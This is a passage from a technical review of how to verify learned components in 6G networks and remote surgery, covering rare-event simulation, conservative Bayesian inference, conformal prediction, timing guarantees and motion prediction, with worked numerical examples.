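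A simulator can produce failures much faster than a real network, but simulation with randomly drawn conditions is still slow. After *N* runs, the relative error of the estimated failure probability *p* is about 1/√(*Np*). López and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability of one in 100,000 to within 1% therefore takes a billion runs.

Importance sampling changes the simulated conditions so that failures occur more often, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. For example, an engineer could make deep fades 1,000 times more common and count each resulting failure as a thousandth of a failure. The simulation must still include every condition that can cause a failure. If it never includes two blocked antennas at once, it will miss failures with that cause, however many times the engineer runs it.

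Subset simulation approaches the failure in stages. It starts with, say, 10,000 random runs and keeps the 10% that came closest to failing. It then generates variations of these runs, discards any that are further from failure than the 10% cut-off, and again keeps the worst 10%. After six stages, the remaining conditions have a probability of one in a million. López and colleagues applied the method to a device connected to four base stations and estimated an outage probability of about 4 in 10 billion from roughly 91,000 samples. Plain simulation would need 2.5 billion runs on average to produce one such outage.

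This works well when a system approaches failure gradually, as when a signal steadily weakens, but a learned component may not fail that way. The neural receiver in Elnashar's simulations failed with an unfamiliar pilot setting, which a search that varied only signal strength and speed would have missed. The estimated probability also applies only to the simulation. If the simulator doesn't include a metal door that blocks the signal to a monitor, no sampling method can estimate how often the door causes a missed alarm.

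### Starting from earlier evidence

A manufacturer usually knows something about a system before testing it. Earlier versions may have worked well for years, and Bayesian inference can take this into account. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing the assessor's beliefs about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. But an assessor who chooses an optimistic prior can justify almost any claim.

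Conservative Bayesian inference limits this freedom. The assessor makes only a few statements that evidence can support, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. Suppose the assessor has confidence *θ* that the failure probability is at most *ε*, and wants to show that it is at most *b*, a higher value. In the worst case, a good component fails with probability *ε* and a bad one with a probability just above *b*. After *n* trials without a failure, the confidence that the component meets the limit *b* is then

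*θ*e^(−*nε*)/[*θ*e^(−*nε*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*nb*)]

An assessor who is already 90% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10 million needs about 830,000 failure-free trials to become 95% confident that it is below one in a million. An assessor who starts at 50% confidence needs 3.3 million, slightly more than the ordinary zero-failure test requires. The first assessor needs fewer trials only because of the earlier evidence.

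A single failure can reduce the worst-case confidence to zero. This is because the assessor's statement is also consistent with a prior in which every good component has a failure rate of exactly zero, and one failure rules out that rate. To avoid this, the assessor also has to justify a lowest plausible failure rate.

The records also need to show which type of failure occurred. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a self-driving car's plans. They found that counting failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use the records conservatively. A hospital that logs only how often an alarm filter was wrong would be missing the same information.

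Salako and Muhammad also describe an application to staged deployment, in which a few vehicles enter service first and more are added gradually if those operate safely. The decision to expand depends on the probability that the next period will pass without a failure. Salako (2025) derives worst-case values for that probability in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. A hospital could introduce an alarm filter in the same way, starting on a ward where nurses also watch the patients directly.

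Earlier evidence and new trials do not protect against a cause of failure that is absent from both. Suppose the assessor's 90% confidence comes from a hospital where no patient has the rare rhythm that the filter always misses. Another 830,000 trials on recordings from that hospital would raise the confidence to 95% without ever testing the filter on that rhythm.

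## What can statistical calibration guarantee?

Statistical calibration changes a model's output, while tests only estimate how often the model is wrong. Calibration uses the model's errors on past cases to turn each new prediction into a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability. A scheduler can then plan for the longest delay in the range instead of relying on a single forecast.

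Conformal prediction is the main method of this kind. It works with any model and doesn't require engineers to know the distribution of the errors. Its most common form, split conformal prediction, uses a set of cases that the model did not see in training.

### From past errors to a range

Suppose a learned model predicts how long the next message will take to arrive. The steps below follow *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021), but the numbers are invented.

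1. Choose a score that is large when the model is badly wrong. Here it is the gap between the predicted and the actual delay.
2. Run the model on *n* new messages, the calibration set, and sort their scores. For 19 messages, the scores in milliseconds might be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.3, 2.8, 3.6 and 7.0.
3. Choose a permitted miss rate *α* and find the score at position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a miss rate of 10%, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the eighteenth score is 3.6 ms.
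4. For each new message, output every delay whose score would be no larger than that. If the model predicts 12 ms, the range is 8.4 to 15.6 ms.

If the new message arises under the same conditions as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions in the combined list. The probability that it is among the 18 smallest is therefore 18 in 20, or 90%. This argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. A poor model has larger errors, so its ranges are wider, but they still contain the true delay 90% of the time. In general, if no two scores are equal,

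1 − *α* ≤ *P*(the range contains the true value) ≤ 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1)

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order doesn't change their joint probability. Independent cases from unchanged conditions meet this requirement, and so do some dependent cases. *Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction* (Cohen, Park and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a transmission whose known pilot signals and unknown data pass through the same radio channel. The shared channel makes them dependent, but it affects them all in the same way, so their order doesn't matter. If a model were calibrated on delays recorded at night and used during visiting hours, the calibration delays would not be exchangeable with the new ones.

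For a classifier, the output is a set of classes. An alarm filter could output "harmless", "dangerous" or both, and suppress an alarm only if the set excludes "dangerous". To limit missed alarms, the hospital would calibrate the filter on dangerous rhythms alone, because harmless traces would otherwise dominate the average error rate.

### The price of a small miss rate

If the permitted miss rate in the delay example falls to 5%, *k* becomes 19 and the range widens to 5–19 ms. At 1%, *k* is 20, but there are only 19 scores. The method then returns every possible delay, so the range always includes the true delay but is not useful.

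The range is finite only if *n* is at least 1/*α* − 1. A miss rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore requires at least 99,999 calibration cases. With 99,998, the range includes every possible value. The table lists this minimum for the targets in earlier examples.

| Permitted miss rate | Minimum calibration set | Time to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 messages | 0.1 seconds at 1,000 messages a second |
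| 5 in 10,000 (alarm filter) | 1,999 dangerous rhythms | over 5 months in a 500-bed hospital |
| 1 in 100,000 (draft 6G baseline) | 99,999 messages | 100 seconds |
| 1.8 in a million (packet loss for surgery in one room) | about 556,000 messages | 9 minutes |
| 1 in 3.6 trillion (movement predictor) | 3.6 trillion predictions | 114 years on one robot |

The times for messages are optimistic, because they treat neighbouring messages as independent.

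When the calibration set is the minimum size, the largest score alone determines the range. The alarm filter would have to let through every alarm that looked at least as dangerous as the most harmless-looking of the 1,999 rhythms. If someone had mislabelled one harmless trace as dangerous, the filter might let nearly everything through. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, warn that the threshold can vary enormously between calibration sets even when they are slightly larger than the minimum.

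Their remedy is to fit the generalised Pareto distribution to the largest calibration scores and extrapolate to a threshold beyond the data. To allow for error in this estimate, they use the upper end of a confidence interval. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and target miss rates as low as 1 in 100,000, the most cautious version met the target on average in all but one setting, where it fell slightly short. That setting combined the strictest target, the largest calibration set and a realistic learned model. With only 1,000 cases, the calculation failed numerically in up to 85% of runs.

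Pasche and colleagues also forecast the flow of the river Aare in Bern. At 99.99% confidence, the ordinary method gave infinite ranges, while theirs gave finite ones that met the target over 38 years of test data. But a method with exactly the permitted miss rate would have missed only 1.4 days, so the test could not confirm the rate precisely. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that the guarantee requires further assumptions and is asymptotic, meaning that it holds only in the limit of ever more data. Engineers who extrapolate therefore give up conformal prediction's main advantage, a guarantee that holds for small samples and any distribution.

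### Averages over calibration sets and over patients

The basic guarantee, like averaged reliability for a radio link, is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have collected. If the set it did collect happens to contain few large errors, every range will be too narrow until someone recalibrates.

Pasche and colleagues give the formula for this variation. If the scores have no ties, the coverage for a particular calibration set follows a beta distribution with parameters *n* + 1 − *l* and *l*, where *l* is (*n* + 1)*α* rounded down. With 99,999 cases and a target of 1 in 100,000, *l* is 1. The true miss rate then averages 1 in 100,000, but it exceeds that target for 37% of calibration sets and exceeds three times the target for 5%.

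A hospital that wants 95% confidence in its own calibration set needs about 300,000 cases, with the largest score as the threshold. A zero-failure test for the same rate needs the same number. For the alarm filter, the requirement rises from 1,999 dangerous rhythms to about 6,000. Conformal prediction therefore needs as much data as testing does, but it can adjust the output until the model meets the target, whereas a test can only reject a model that misses it.

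The guarantee is also an average over patients, so it can hold even if most of the misses occur in a few patients. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the simplest score for classification tends to produce too many misses in difficult groups and too few in easy ones.

A patient would prefer a guarantee for their own heart trace. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that no method can provide this in a useful form for continuous inputs without assumptions about the data. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage for every individual input under any distribution. Take a trace that has never occurred at one hospital, and a value outside the range the method gives for it. A second hospital is identical except that this trace occurs extremely rarely and always has that value. The calibration data from the two hospitals would almost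 certainly look the same, so the method would give the same range at both and be wrong for that trace at the second. To avoid this, the range must include the value. The same argument applies to every other value, so the method has to return an infinite range at least 90% of the time.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a workable substitute: dividing the cases into groups in advance and calibrating each group separately. The groups could be wards, age bands or types of heart disease. Each group needs its own full calibration set, so a target of 1 in 100,000 for each of 20 wards takes about 2 million cases. A patient with an unrecognised rare rhythm would still be grouped with mostly ordinary patients and have no separate guarantee.

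### Choosing settings

Some learned components, such as schedulers, don't output a prediction that engineers can widen. But they may have adjustable settings, such as transmission power or how evenly they share capacity among users, and an operator can look for settings that make the component reliable enough.

Testing more settings makes it more likely that an unreliable one passes by luck. Suppose an operator tests 20 unreliable settings, each with a 5% chance of passing. The probability that at least one passes is 64%, in which case the operator would install an unreliable setting.

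Learn-then-test corrects for this. It starts by assuming every setting is unreliable and approves one only if the measurements provide strong evidence against that assumption (Simeone, Park and Zecchin, *Conformal Calibration*, 2025). Each test is strict enough that the chance of approving even one unreliable setting stays below a chosen limit. A simple way to achieve this is to divide the 5% equally among the 20 settings, leaving 0.25% for each. To show a loss rate below 1 in 100,000, each setting would then need about 600,000 messages without a loss, twice as many as a single setting tested alone.

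An adaptive version tests the settings in rounds and drops poor ones early. It measures evidence much like a gambler's winnings, so if bets against the assumption that a setting is unreliable keep making money, the assumption is probably false. Simeone and colleagues compared the two versions on a scheduler that had to keep the average latency of high-priority users below a limit, with at most a 10% risk of approving a setting that exceeded that limit. With the same amount of data, the ordinary version could not approve any setting for limits below 7 ms. The adaptive version also found settings that served the other users more efficiently.

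The experiment limited only average latency. An operator could apply the same procedure to the share of late messages, but would then need the number of trials calculated above.

### Changing conditions and runs of misses

When conditions change in a known way, engineers can give more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new conditions. Simeone and colleagues use this method to estimate a range for how much data would have been left waiting if a network had run a different scheduling program. The network had used each program under different conditions, so an unweighted range might not include the true amount. Weighting corrects for this only if the calibration data include cases similar to the new conditions.

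Online conformal prediction makes no assumption about how conditions change. It adjusts the margin around each prediction after seeing the result. In simplified form, the rule is

new margin = old margin + *γ*(miss − *α*)

where "miss" is 1 if the true value was outside the range and 0 otherwise, and *γ* sets the size of the steps. A miss widens the margin by almost *γ*, and a success narrows it by the much smaller amount *γα*. Adding up all the changes over *T* predictions gives

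share of misses = *α* + (final margin − initial margin)/(*γT*)

The margin cannot grow without limit, because misses stop once the range is wide enough to contain every possible value. The last term therefore shrinks as *T* grows, so the share of misses approaches *α* for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent chose to cause errors.

However, this guarantee limits the total number of misses, not their timing. Suppose the target is 1 in 100,000, the margin is 5 ms and *γ* is 0.5 ms. If a person steps in front of the antenna and the prediction error jumps to 15 ms, the method misses 20 times in a row before the margin is wide enough. At one message per millisecond, these misses last 20 ms, which is 20 times a surgical robot's survival time. If the scheduler reserved too little capacity because of them, the robot would stop. Yet 20 misses in 2 million messages, or about 33 minutes of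 operation, still meet the long-run target. Over a full day, the target allows 864 misses, which could all occur within one second.

A larger *γ* would shorten the run but make the margin jump after every isolated miss. An engineer could also define a miss as two consecutive late messages, so that the method limits interruptions directly. The target would then have to be much stricter, and the method would still learn only from interruptions that had already happened.

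*Guaranteed Dynamic Scheduling of Ultra-Reliable Low-Latency Traffic via Conformal Prediction* (Cohen, Park and colleagues, 2023) applied online conformal prediction to a scheduler that reserves time slots for urgent messages, based on a forecast of how many will arrive, and leaves the rest for ordinary traffic. In the simulation, a frame of 12 slots counted as a success if every urgent message got a slot in time, and the target was success in 90% of frames. When the forecast was too low, a conventional scheduler succeeded in 82% of frames. When the forecast was too high, it succeeded in 98% but left 45% of slots for ordinary traffic. The conformal scheduler met the target with either forecast, and left 66% of slots free with the high one.

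With the high forecast, calibration therefore made the urgent service less reliable. This was intended, because the method treats success above the target as wasted capacity. That makes sense for a network operator, but it would be dangerous on a medical link if the operator had set the target too low. A hospital would need to treat the target as a safety requirement and set it before anyone optimised capacity.

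The method also requires feedback on whether each prediction was right. This feedback is easy to get for delays, since a device can report that a message missed its slot. An alarm filter gets no such report when it suppresses a real alarm, unless a nurse or a second monitor discovers the patient's condition.

### Fixing the size first

A network may be unable to act on a large set. For example, a base station with time to try only two radio beams cannot use a list of five, however reliable the list is. *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the procedure. It starts with the largest set the system can handle and then estimates how often that set will omit the correct answer.

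For a limit that applies to every case, the estimated miss rate is

(*S* + *q*)/((*n* + 1)*q*)

where *S* is the sum of the calibration scores and *q* is the score of the best candidate left out of the set. Suppose a receiver can protect two of four channels from interference. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a channel, and 999 calibration scores add up to 200. If the model gives the best excluded channel a 2% probability, *q* is 3.9 and the estimated miss rate is 5.2%. The receiver can then decide whether to act on the set.

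This estimate cannot be lower than 1/(*n* + 1), so a stated miss rate of 1 in 100,000 again requires at least 99,999 calibration cases.

The method guarantees only an average across cases, so its stated miss rate can be too low for an individual case. It scores each miss as 1 divided by the miss rate it had stated for that case, so a miss at a stated 5% counts as 20 and one at a stated 50% counts as 2. Successes count as zero. The method guarantees that the average score over all cases is at most one, which penalises confident mistakes heavily but doesn't rule them out for a particular patient.

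When the average set size is limited, Su and colleagues instead guarantee with high confidence that the stated miss rate is at least as high as the true one. In their main experiments, this had to hold for 90% of calibration sets. If ten hospitals calibrated their systems separately, on average one could get a stated rate that was too low. A hospital can demand more confidence, but it must then accept a higher stated rate or use a larger calibration set.

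### How strict were the wireless experiments?

The 2022 study by Cohen and colleagues was the first to apply conformal prediction to communication systems. Later work has extended the method to many more tasks, but the targets have stayed modest.

| Study | Task and data | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2022 | Identify which of 8 symbols a simulated transmitter with imperfect hardware sent | 90% coverage | Met; the uncalibrated model fell short when data were scarce |
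| Cohen and colleagues, 2022 | Recognise one of 24 types of radio signal; 4,800 examples for training and calibration | 90% coverage | Met on average; the uncalibrated model fell short |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2022 | Predict signal strength in two measured series | 90% over time | Met, with ranges about 8% wider |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2023 | Reserve slots for urgent messages; 4,000 simulated frames | 99% of frames | Approached the target even with poor forecasts |
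| Simeone and colleagues | Choose candidate beams over 10,000 steps | Average signal loss of at most 10% against the best beam | Met; adapting the margin to each input gave smaller sets |
| Su and colleagues | Find interference on one of 4 Wi-Fi channels; simulated signals | Stated miss rates not too low on average | Met; the model's own estimates were often too low |
| Su and colleagues | Estimate a user's distance well enough to aim a beam; 5,000 simulated cases per noise level | Same | Met; the model's own estimates were far too low |
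| Su and colleagues | Find the best of 8 beams in a simulated outdoor area with 85,157 user positions | Stated miss rate high enough for 90% of calibration sets | Met |

These results support the theory and show that a model's own confidence is a poor substitute for calibration. Su and colleagues ran each experiment 500 times with different calibration and test cases, so their results are unlikely to be due to luck. But in each run they drew both sets at random from the same data, which makes the cases exchangeable by design. Exchangeability is not assured when a hospital calibrates a model in spring and uses it in autumn.

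The strictest fixed target in the table allows failures in 1% of frames. The alarm filter's limit of 5 misses in 10,000 is 20 times stricter, and the packet loss limit for surgery in one room, 1.8 in a million, is more than 5,000 times stricter. These ratios are only rough because the studies count different kinds of failure. Still, at 1,000 messages a second, a link with a 1% failure rate would fail about ten times a second.

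The researchers chose easy targets partly for illustration, and the mathematics is equally valid at stricter ones. Simeone and colleagues mention a latency limit of 1 ms for 99.99% of users as a possible goal. The experiments didn't test whether real radio conditions stay similar enough, for long enough, to collect hundreds of thousands of calibration cases and still use them afterwards. A run of 4,000 frames is too short to test this, because at a miss rate of 1 in 100,000 it would be expected to contain 0.04 misses.

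### Black boxes and wide ranges

Simeone and colleagues recommend calibration mainly because network operators increasingly buy learned components from outside vendors. Operators usually cannot inspect or retrain these components. They currently install them and hope that the training data resembled the local network. Calibration requires only some local data, either the component's outputs or access to its settings, and a little extra computation. A hospital could calibrate a purchased alarm filter on its own patients' data without the vendor's cooperation, and recalibrate it whenever an update changed its scores.

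This is a strong argument when the alternative is to trust the vendor's average accuracy. But a valid range may be too wide to use. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case of a score that is pure noise, where the prediction sets contain randomly chosen answers, but enough of them to meet the coverage target. Simeone and colleagues also acknowledge that wide sets can force a network to reserve far more capacity than it needs.

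A better score can help without any change to the model. In an example from the same paper, a device shares a frequency with a licensed user and must limit its power based on a forecast of the channel between them. The channel might stay steady or suddenly weaken. A standard score produced one wide range covering both possibilities and everything between them, so the device transmitted at very low power. A score based on several sampled forecasts produced separate narrow ranges, so the device could safely transmit at higher power. However, designing such a score requires an engineer who understands the problem and a vendor component that provides more than a single number.

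The harm from a wide range depends on the application. If the alarm filter cannot exclude "dangerous", the alarm goes through and the nurse checks a patient who may be well. If a movement predictor's range is ten centimetres wide, the robot cannot safely act on any value in it and has to switch to a fallback.

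## Can a learned component meet its deadline every time?

Calibration controls how often a model's output is right, but not when it arrives. If a movement predictor needs 3 ms for each forecast and the robot needs one every millisecond, even a perfect forecast comes too late to use. A late output counts as missing, just as a late packet does, and can be worse than a missing one because other parts of the system have waited for it. *Real-Time dApps for AI-RAN* (O'Shea, Pennybacker and Kharchenko, 2026) describes a base station that requests a schedule for its next transmissions from a separate program. If the reply is late, the base station schedules them conventionally, but it has already lost the waiting time, and its next decision may rest on outdated information.

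An accuracy test does not show whether a component meets its deadline. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) ran the same image classifier in two ways on a small NVIDIA Jetson computer, with a deadline of 100 ms per image. One version used the general-purpose processor (CPU) and the other the graphics processor (GPU), which performs many calculations in parallel. When other programs kept the computer busy, the CPU version's answers did not change, but its mean time rose from 14.5 to 104 ms, and the slowest 1% of runs took at least 165 ms. The GPU version stayed below 11 ms in at least 99% of runs. Both versions would have passed an accuracy test. They also used different software and numerical precision, so the choice of processor may not explain the whole difference in timing.

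### Average, tail and worst case

Developers usually report a model's mean or median inference time, which is the time it takes to produce one output. High percentiles describe the slower runs; 99% of runs finish within the 99th-percentile time. Worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest a program can take on particular hardware, for any permitted input and any state of the machine. The slowest run in a test may be far shorter than the WCET, so guaranteeing a deadline requires a calculated upper limit on the WCET.

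*TransGHOST* (2026) describes software that reconstructs the tissue hidden behind a surgeon's instruments during eye operations. The software has a limit of 100 ms per video frame. The median processing time was 51.7 ms and the 95th percentile was 85.5 ms, but the 99th percentile was 101.4 ms. At 30 frames a second, about one frame every three seconds would exceed the limit. Most of the variation came from the image alignment step, which took a median of 20.3 ms and a maximum of 62.6 ms.

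For a control link with 1,000 outputs a second, even a limit on the 99.9th percentile allows one late output every second.

### What a 20 ms limit leaves for the model

The time available to a model depends on which delays the time limit covers. 3GPP's *Overview on video, imaging and audio professional applications* divides the delay of a medical imaging system into image capture, a trip through the network, processing, a second trip through the network, and display. The "end-to-end latency" in its requirements covers only one of the network trips.

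The table estimates the delay for surgical video over 400 km, first from camera to screen and then for the network alone. The encoding time comes from *TeleMultiStream* (2026), a video system for remote-controlled robots that takes about 4 ms in its faster modes and 20 ms in a slower one.

| Stage | Camera to screen | Network only | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture at 120 frames a second | 8.3 ms | | Assumed frame rate |
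| Encoding | 4 ms | | Measured |
| Radio access at both ends | 4 ms | 4 ms | Assumed |
| 400 km of fibre | 2 ms | 2 ms | Calculated |
| Routers and switches | 1 ms | 1 ms | Assumed |
| Decoding | 4 ms | | Assumed |
| Display at 120 frames a second | 8.3 ms | | Assumed frame rate |
| Total before learned processing | 31.6 ms | 7 ms | |
| Left of 20 ms | None | 13 ms | |

If the 20 ms had to cover everything from camera to screen, the system would exceed it before any model ran. The total is also optimistic, since *TeleMultiStream* took 60 to 66 ms from camera to screen. Under 3GPP's definition, learned receivers and schedulers share the remaining 13 ms with queues and further retransmissions. Real networks may leave less time. *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026) tested a robot that steers a wire through blood vessels and measured a median one-way delay of 8.6 ms for commands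 and 16.8 ms for video. That would leave about 3 ms of the 20 ms for video.

A model that runs outside the network to enhance video or predict movement needs a deadline based on how much delay the surgeon can tolerate. This delay is teleoperation latency, which *Expert Consensus‐Based Technical Guidelines for Remote Robotic‐Assisted Surgery and Procedures* defines as the time from the surgeon moving the control to seeing the instrument move on screen. On the shortest route in Tai and colleagues' study, the network round trip, video coding and display add up to about 58 ms, with no separate allowance for the camera or the robot's mechanics.

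With a limit of 100 ms, at most 42 ms would remain for a model. *TransGHOST* allotted the whole 100 ms to processing, so even its median processing time would be too long. With the Brazilian team's limit of 200 ms, its processing would fit even at the 99th percentile.

The 2 ms loop in one room leaves much less time, because a transmission with one retransmission takes almost all of the 2 ms on standard 5G equipment and about half on faster devices. A learned receiver must process both the original transmission and the retransmission, so even with faster devices it could add at most about half a millisecond of delay to each.

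### How fast are learned receivers?

5G divides time into slots, commonly 1 or 0.5 ms long. A receiver that takes longer than a slot to process each one will fall behind unless it can work on several at once. Wiesmayr, Cammerer and colleagues designed a receiver that refines its estimate in repeated steps (*Design of a Standard-Compliant Real-Time Neural Receiver for 5G NR*, 2024). On an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, it took 0.27 ms plus 0.35 ms per step. The full eight-step version would take about 3.1 ms, so they cut it to two steps to stay within 1 ms. The shorter version needed up to about 17% more signal power relative to noise for the same error rate.

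O'Shea and colleagues timed a neural receiver on a DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer, for a narrow and a wide radio channel. *LOLLA* (2026) measures the time a learned link-adaptation function takes from collecting the data to returning the decision. Elnashar also used an older workstation GPU to time the neural receiver that failed with the unfamiliar pilot setting.

| Component | Hardware | Typical time | Tail | Time available |
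|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver, narrow channel (O'Shea and colleagues) | DGX Spark | 0.082 ms | 0.112 ms (99.9th percentile) | 0.15 ms |
| Receiver, wide channel (O'Shea and colleagues) | DGX Spark | 0.272 ms | 0.523 ms (99.9th percentile) | 0.5 ms |
| Link adaptation (*LOLLA*) | NVIDIA L20 | 0.36 ms | – | 0.5 ms |
| Receiver, two steps (Wiesmayr and colleagues) | NVIDIA A100 | 0.97 ms | – | 1 ms |
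| Receiver (Elnashar) | Quadro RTX 6000 | 24.1 ms | 28.8 ms (slowest of 100) | 1 ms |

Learned receivers can therefore be fast enough on suitable hardware, at least most of the time. The two-step receiver has only 0.03 ms to spare, so a 3% slowdown would make it late. On the wide channel, the DGX Spark's median processing time is well within the slot, but its 99.9th percentile exceeds it.

O'Shea and colleagues also ran a learned equaliser, which corrects signal distortion, more than 260,000 times in a live radio cell, and the base station never had to fall back on its conventional method. By the zero-failure rule, this result is compatible with a failure rate as high as one in about 87,000 runs. At one run per half-millisecond slot, 260,000 runs take little more than two minutes.

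Software can affect speed as much as hardware. In *InterfO-RAN* (2025), the same interference detector took 3.7 ms on an A100 with one software library and 0.52 ms with another. *Neural CRC Prediction for 5G NR URLLC* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether a packet will fail its error check. The fastest version took 1.35 ms on an NVIDIA L4, but the model's own computation took only 0.3 ms of that, and converting data formats took most of the rest. A software update could therefore make a component miss its deadline even if the model hasn't changed, so engineers would need to repeat the timing tests after every update.

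### Why the same model takes different times

An ordinary neural network performs the same calculations for every input, which should make its timing predictable. *Energy-Latency Trade-offs in O-RAN with Distributed Baseband Processing and AI Inference* (2026) calculates inference time as

time = time to read the input + operations/operations per second + time to write the output

For a given network and input size, the number of operations is fixed, but the other quantities depend on what the hardware is doing.

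In *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), an aviation study, researchers generated code with no input-dependent branches and ran it ten times on an NVIDIA GPU. The first layer always took about 0.32 ms, but the whole network took from 16 to 54 ms. Since the program did the same work each time, they attributed the variation to the hardware.

Sharing a processor is a common cause of missed deadlines. A GPU cannot interrupt a block of work it has started, so an urgent task may have to wait for a long one to finish. *ScaleRAN* (Hamard, Leguay et al., 2026) shared a GPU between a 5G decoder and other AI programs. The decoder's workload changed from one time slot to the next, so a learned model predicted its decoding time and reserved enough of the GPU. Conformal prediction calibrated this forecast for a miss rate of 1%. The decoder missed only 0.04% of its deadlines,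 but with 2,000 slots a second it would still miss nearly one every second.

Sharing a computer can also make the slowest responses slower without changing the median. O'Shea and colleagues sent scheduling requests to a separate program on the same computer, with a deadline of 0.1 ms. The median response time was 0.013 ms whether or not the computer was also running a live radio cell. With the cell running, the 99.9th percentile rose from 0.016 ms to 0.181 ms, and 0.35% of requests were late. Running the scheduling function inside the base station's own program kept the 99.9th percentile at 0.005 ms, but a fault in the function could then crash the base station, whereas a separate program can crash and restart on its own.

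Memory contention has a similar effect, because a processor waits for data while other programs use the same memory. Heat is another cause, since a hot chip lowers its clock speed to prevent damage. A short test on a cool device may miss this. Swami monitored the Jetson for such slowdowns and found none.

Batching, or processing several inputs together, uses a GPU more efficiently but makes the first input wait for the last. At 60 video frames a second, the first frame in a batch of four waits 50 ms before processing begins.

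Some models also do more computation for some inputs than for others, for example by stopping early when a case looks easy. Such a model would be slowest on difficult heart traces, which may include the dangerous ones.

### What timing analysis can prove

Static analysis calculates an upper limit on a program's running time without running it. *Real-Time Aware IP-Networking for Resource-Constrained Embedded Devices* (2024) explains that the analysis finds the longest path through the program, counts the instructions and converts them to time using the processor's speed. If the model of the processor is correct, no run can exceed this limit. However, the analysis is not always feasible for complex programs. It also requires detailed knowledge of the hardware, and the aviation study concludes that nobody can guarantee a worst-case execution time on NVIDIA GPUs because their inner workings are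 not public.

Engineers can design hardware that is easier to analyse. In Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues' *MultiVic* (2025), each processor core has its own memory, so cores never compete for it. A separate core moves data on a fixed schedule, which must allow for the slowest possible access to main memory. The schedule works only if the neural network's data flow does not depend on its input.

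The prototype, which runs on a reprogrammable chip, took about 4.3 seconds to multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, which takes about a billion multiplications. The neural receiver that Elnashar timed needs about 1.5 billion operations for each 1 ms slot, so the prototype would be thousands of times too slow for it. At the same rate, an alarm filter with a million multiplications would take only about 4 ms, and its deadline would probably be much longer than that. Provable timing is therefore more realistic for a small alarm filter than for a large receiver, although Kirschner and colleagues have not yet run a complete neural network on their design.

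Measurement-based analysis runs the program many times, records the longest time and usually adds a safety margin. It is practical on any hardware, but it proves nothing about conditions that did not occur in those runs. If an engineer had timed the aviation network once, seen 16 ms and added 50%, the resulting limit of 24 ms would have been less than half the longest time in ten runs. A hybrid method measures short sections of the program and adds up the times along the longest path. It covers combinations that no single test run produced, but each section's worst case remains uncertain.

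Probabilistic analysis fits an extreme value distribution to the slowest runs and estimates how often the program will exceed a deadline. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) finds this method feasible and more accurate for neural network inference than for training. Engineers can include the resulting failure rate in a fault tree alongside wrong outputs. As with network delays, the estimate assumes that conditions stay the same. For the scheduling requests on the DGX Spark, an estimate made while the computer was idle would not have applied once the radio cell was running.

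### Predicting movement to hide delay

Prediction can hide a delay that engineers cannot remove, such as the time light takes to travel from Shanghai to Kuwait. Suppose an instrument moves at 50 mm a second and the robot receives each command 100 ms late. The instrument then trails the surgeon's hand by 5 mm. Extrapolating the hand's motion 100 ms ahead removes this error as long as the hand keeps moving steadily.

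The forecast is wrong when the hand changes speed. The table gives this simple method's calculated errors at different horizons (how far ahead it predicts).

| Horizon | Lag without a forecast | Forecast error, hand slows to a stop over 100 ms | Forecast error, hand stops at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0.5 mm | 0.03 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 50 ms | 2.5 mm | 0.6 mm | 2.5 mm |
| 100 ms | 5 mm | 2.5 mm | 5 mm |

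When the surgeon's hand stops suddenly, the forecast error is as large as the lag the forecast was meant to remove, but more dangerous. The instrument goes past the intended point and may cut tissue the surgeon meant to avoid, whereas without a forecast it would arrive late. A learned predictor could do better where surgeons tend to slow down in recognisable ways, but there would be little warning of a sudden reaction to bleeding.

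Short forecasts are much safer. A 10 ms forecast could keep a robot running through nine or ten missing messages with an error of at most half a millimetre in this example, whereas the specification requires it to stop after two. The requirement on the network could then be looser, provided that the predictor was never late.

Force feedback can also use prediction. *Predictive Relative-Velocity Steering for Safe Robotic Manipulator Teleoperation in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes the Smith predictor, a classical method in which a computer beside the surgeon simulates the distant robot and its surroundings, and the surgeon immediately feels the simulated force. When a real measurement arrives, the computer subtracts the force it had simulated for that earlier moment and adds the difference to the current simulated force. If the simulated force is now 2 newtons and the delayed measurement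 was 0.3 newtons higher than its simulated value, the surgeon feels 2.3 newtons.

In a related method, the computer builds a model of the contact between instrument and tissue from the robot's measurements, and the robot carries out only commands that are consistent with this model. This limit makes the system more stable when delays are long, but it does not help if the model is wrong. If the instrument meets a hardened artery where the model has soft tissue, the surgeon feels too little resistance and may press too hard until new measurements arrive. Other systems predict the robot's current position from delayed measurements and block movements that would cause a collision.

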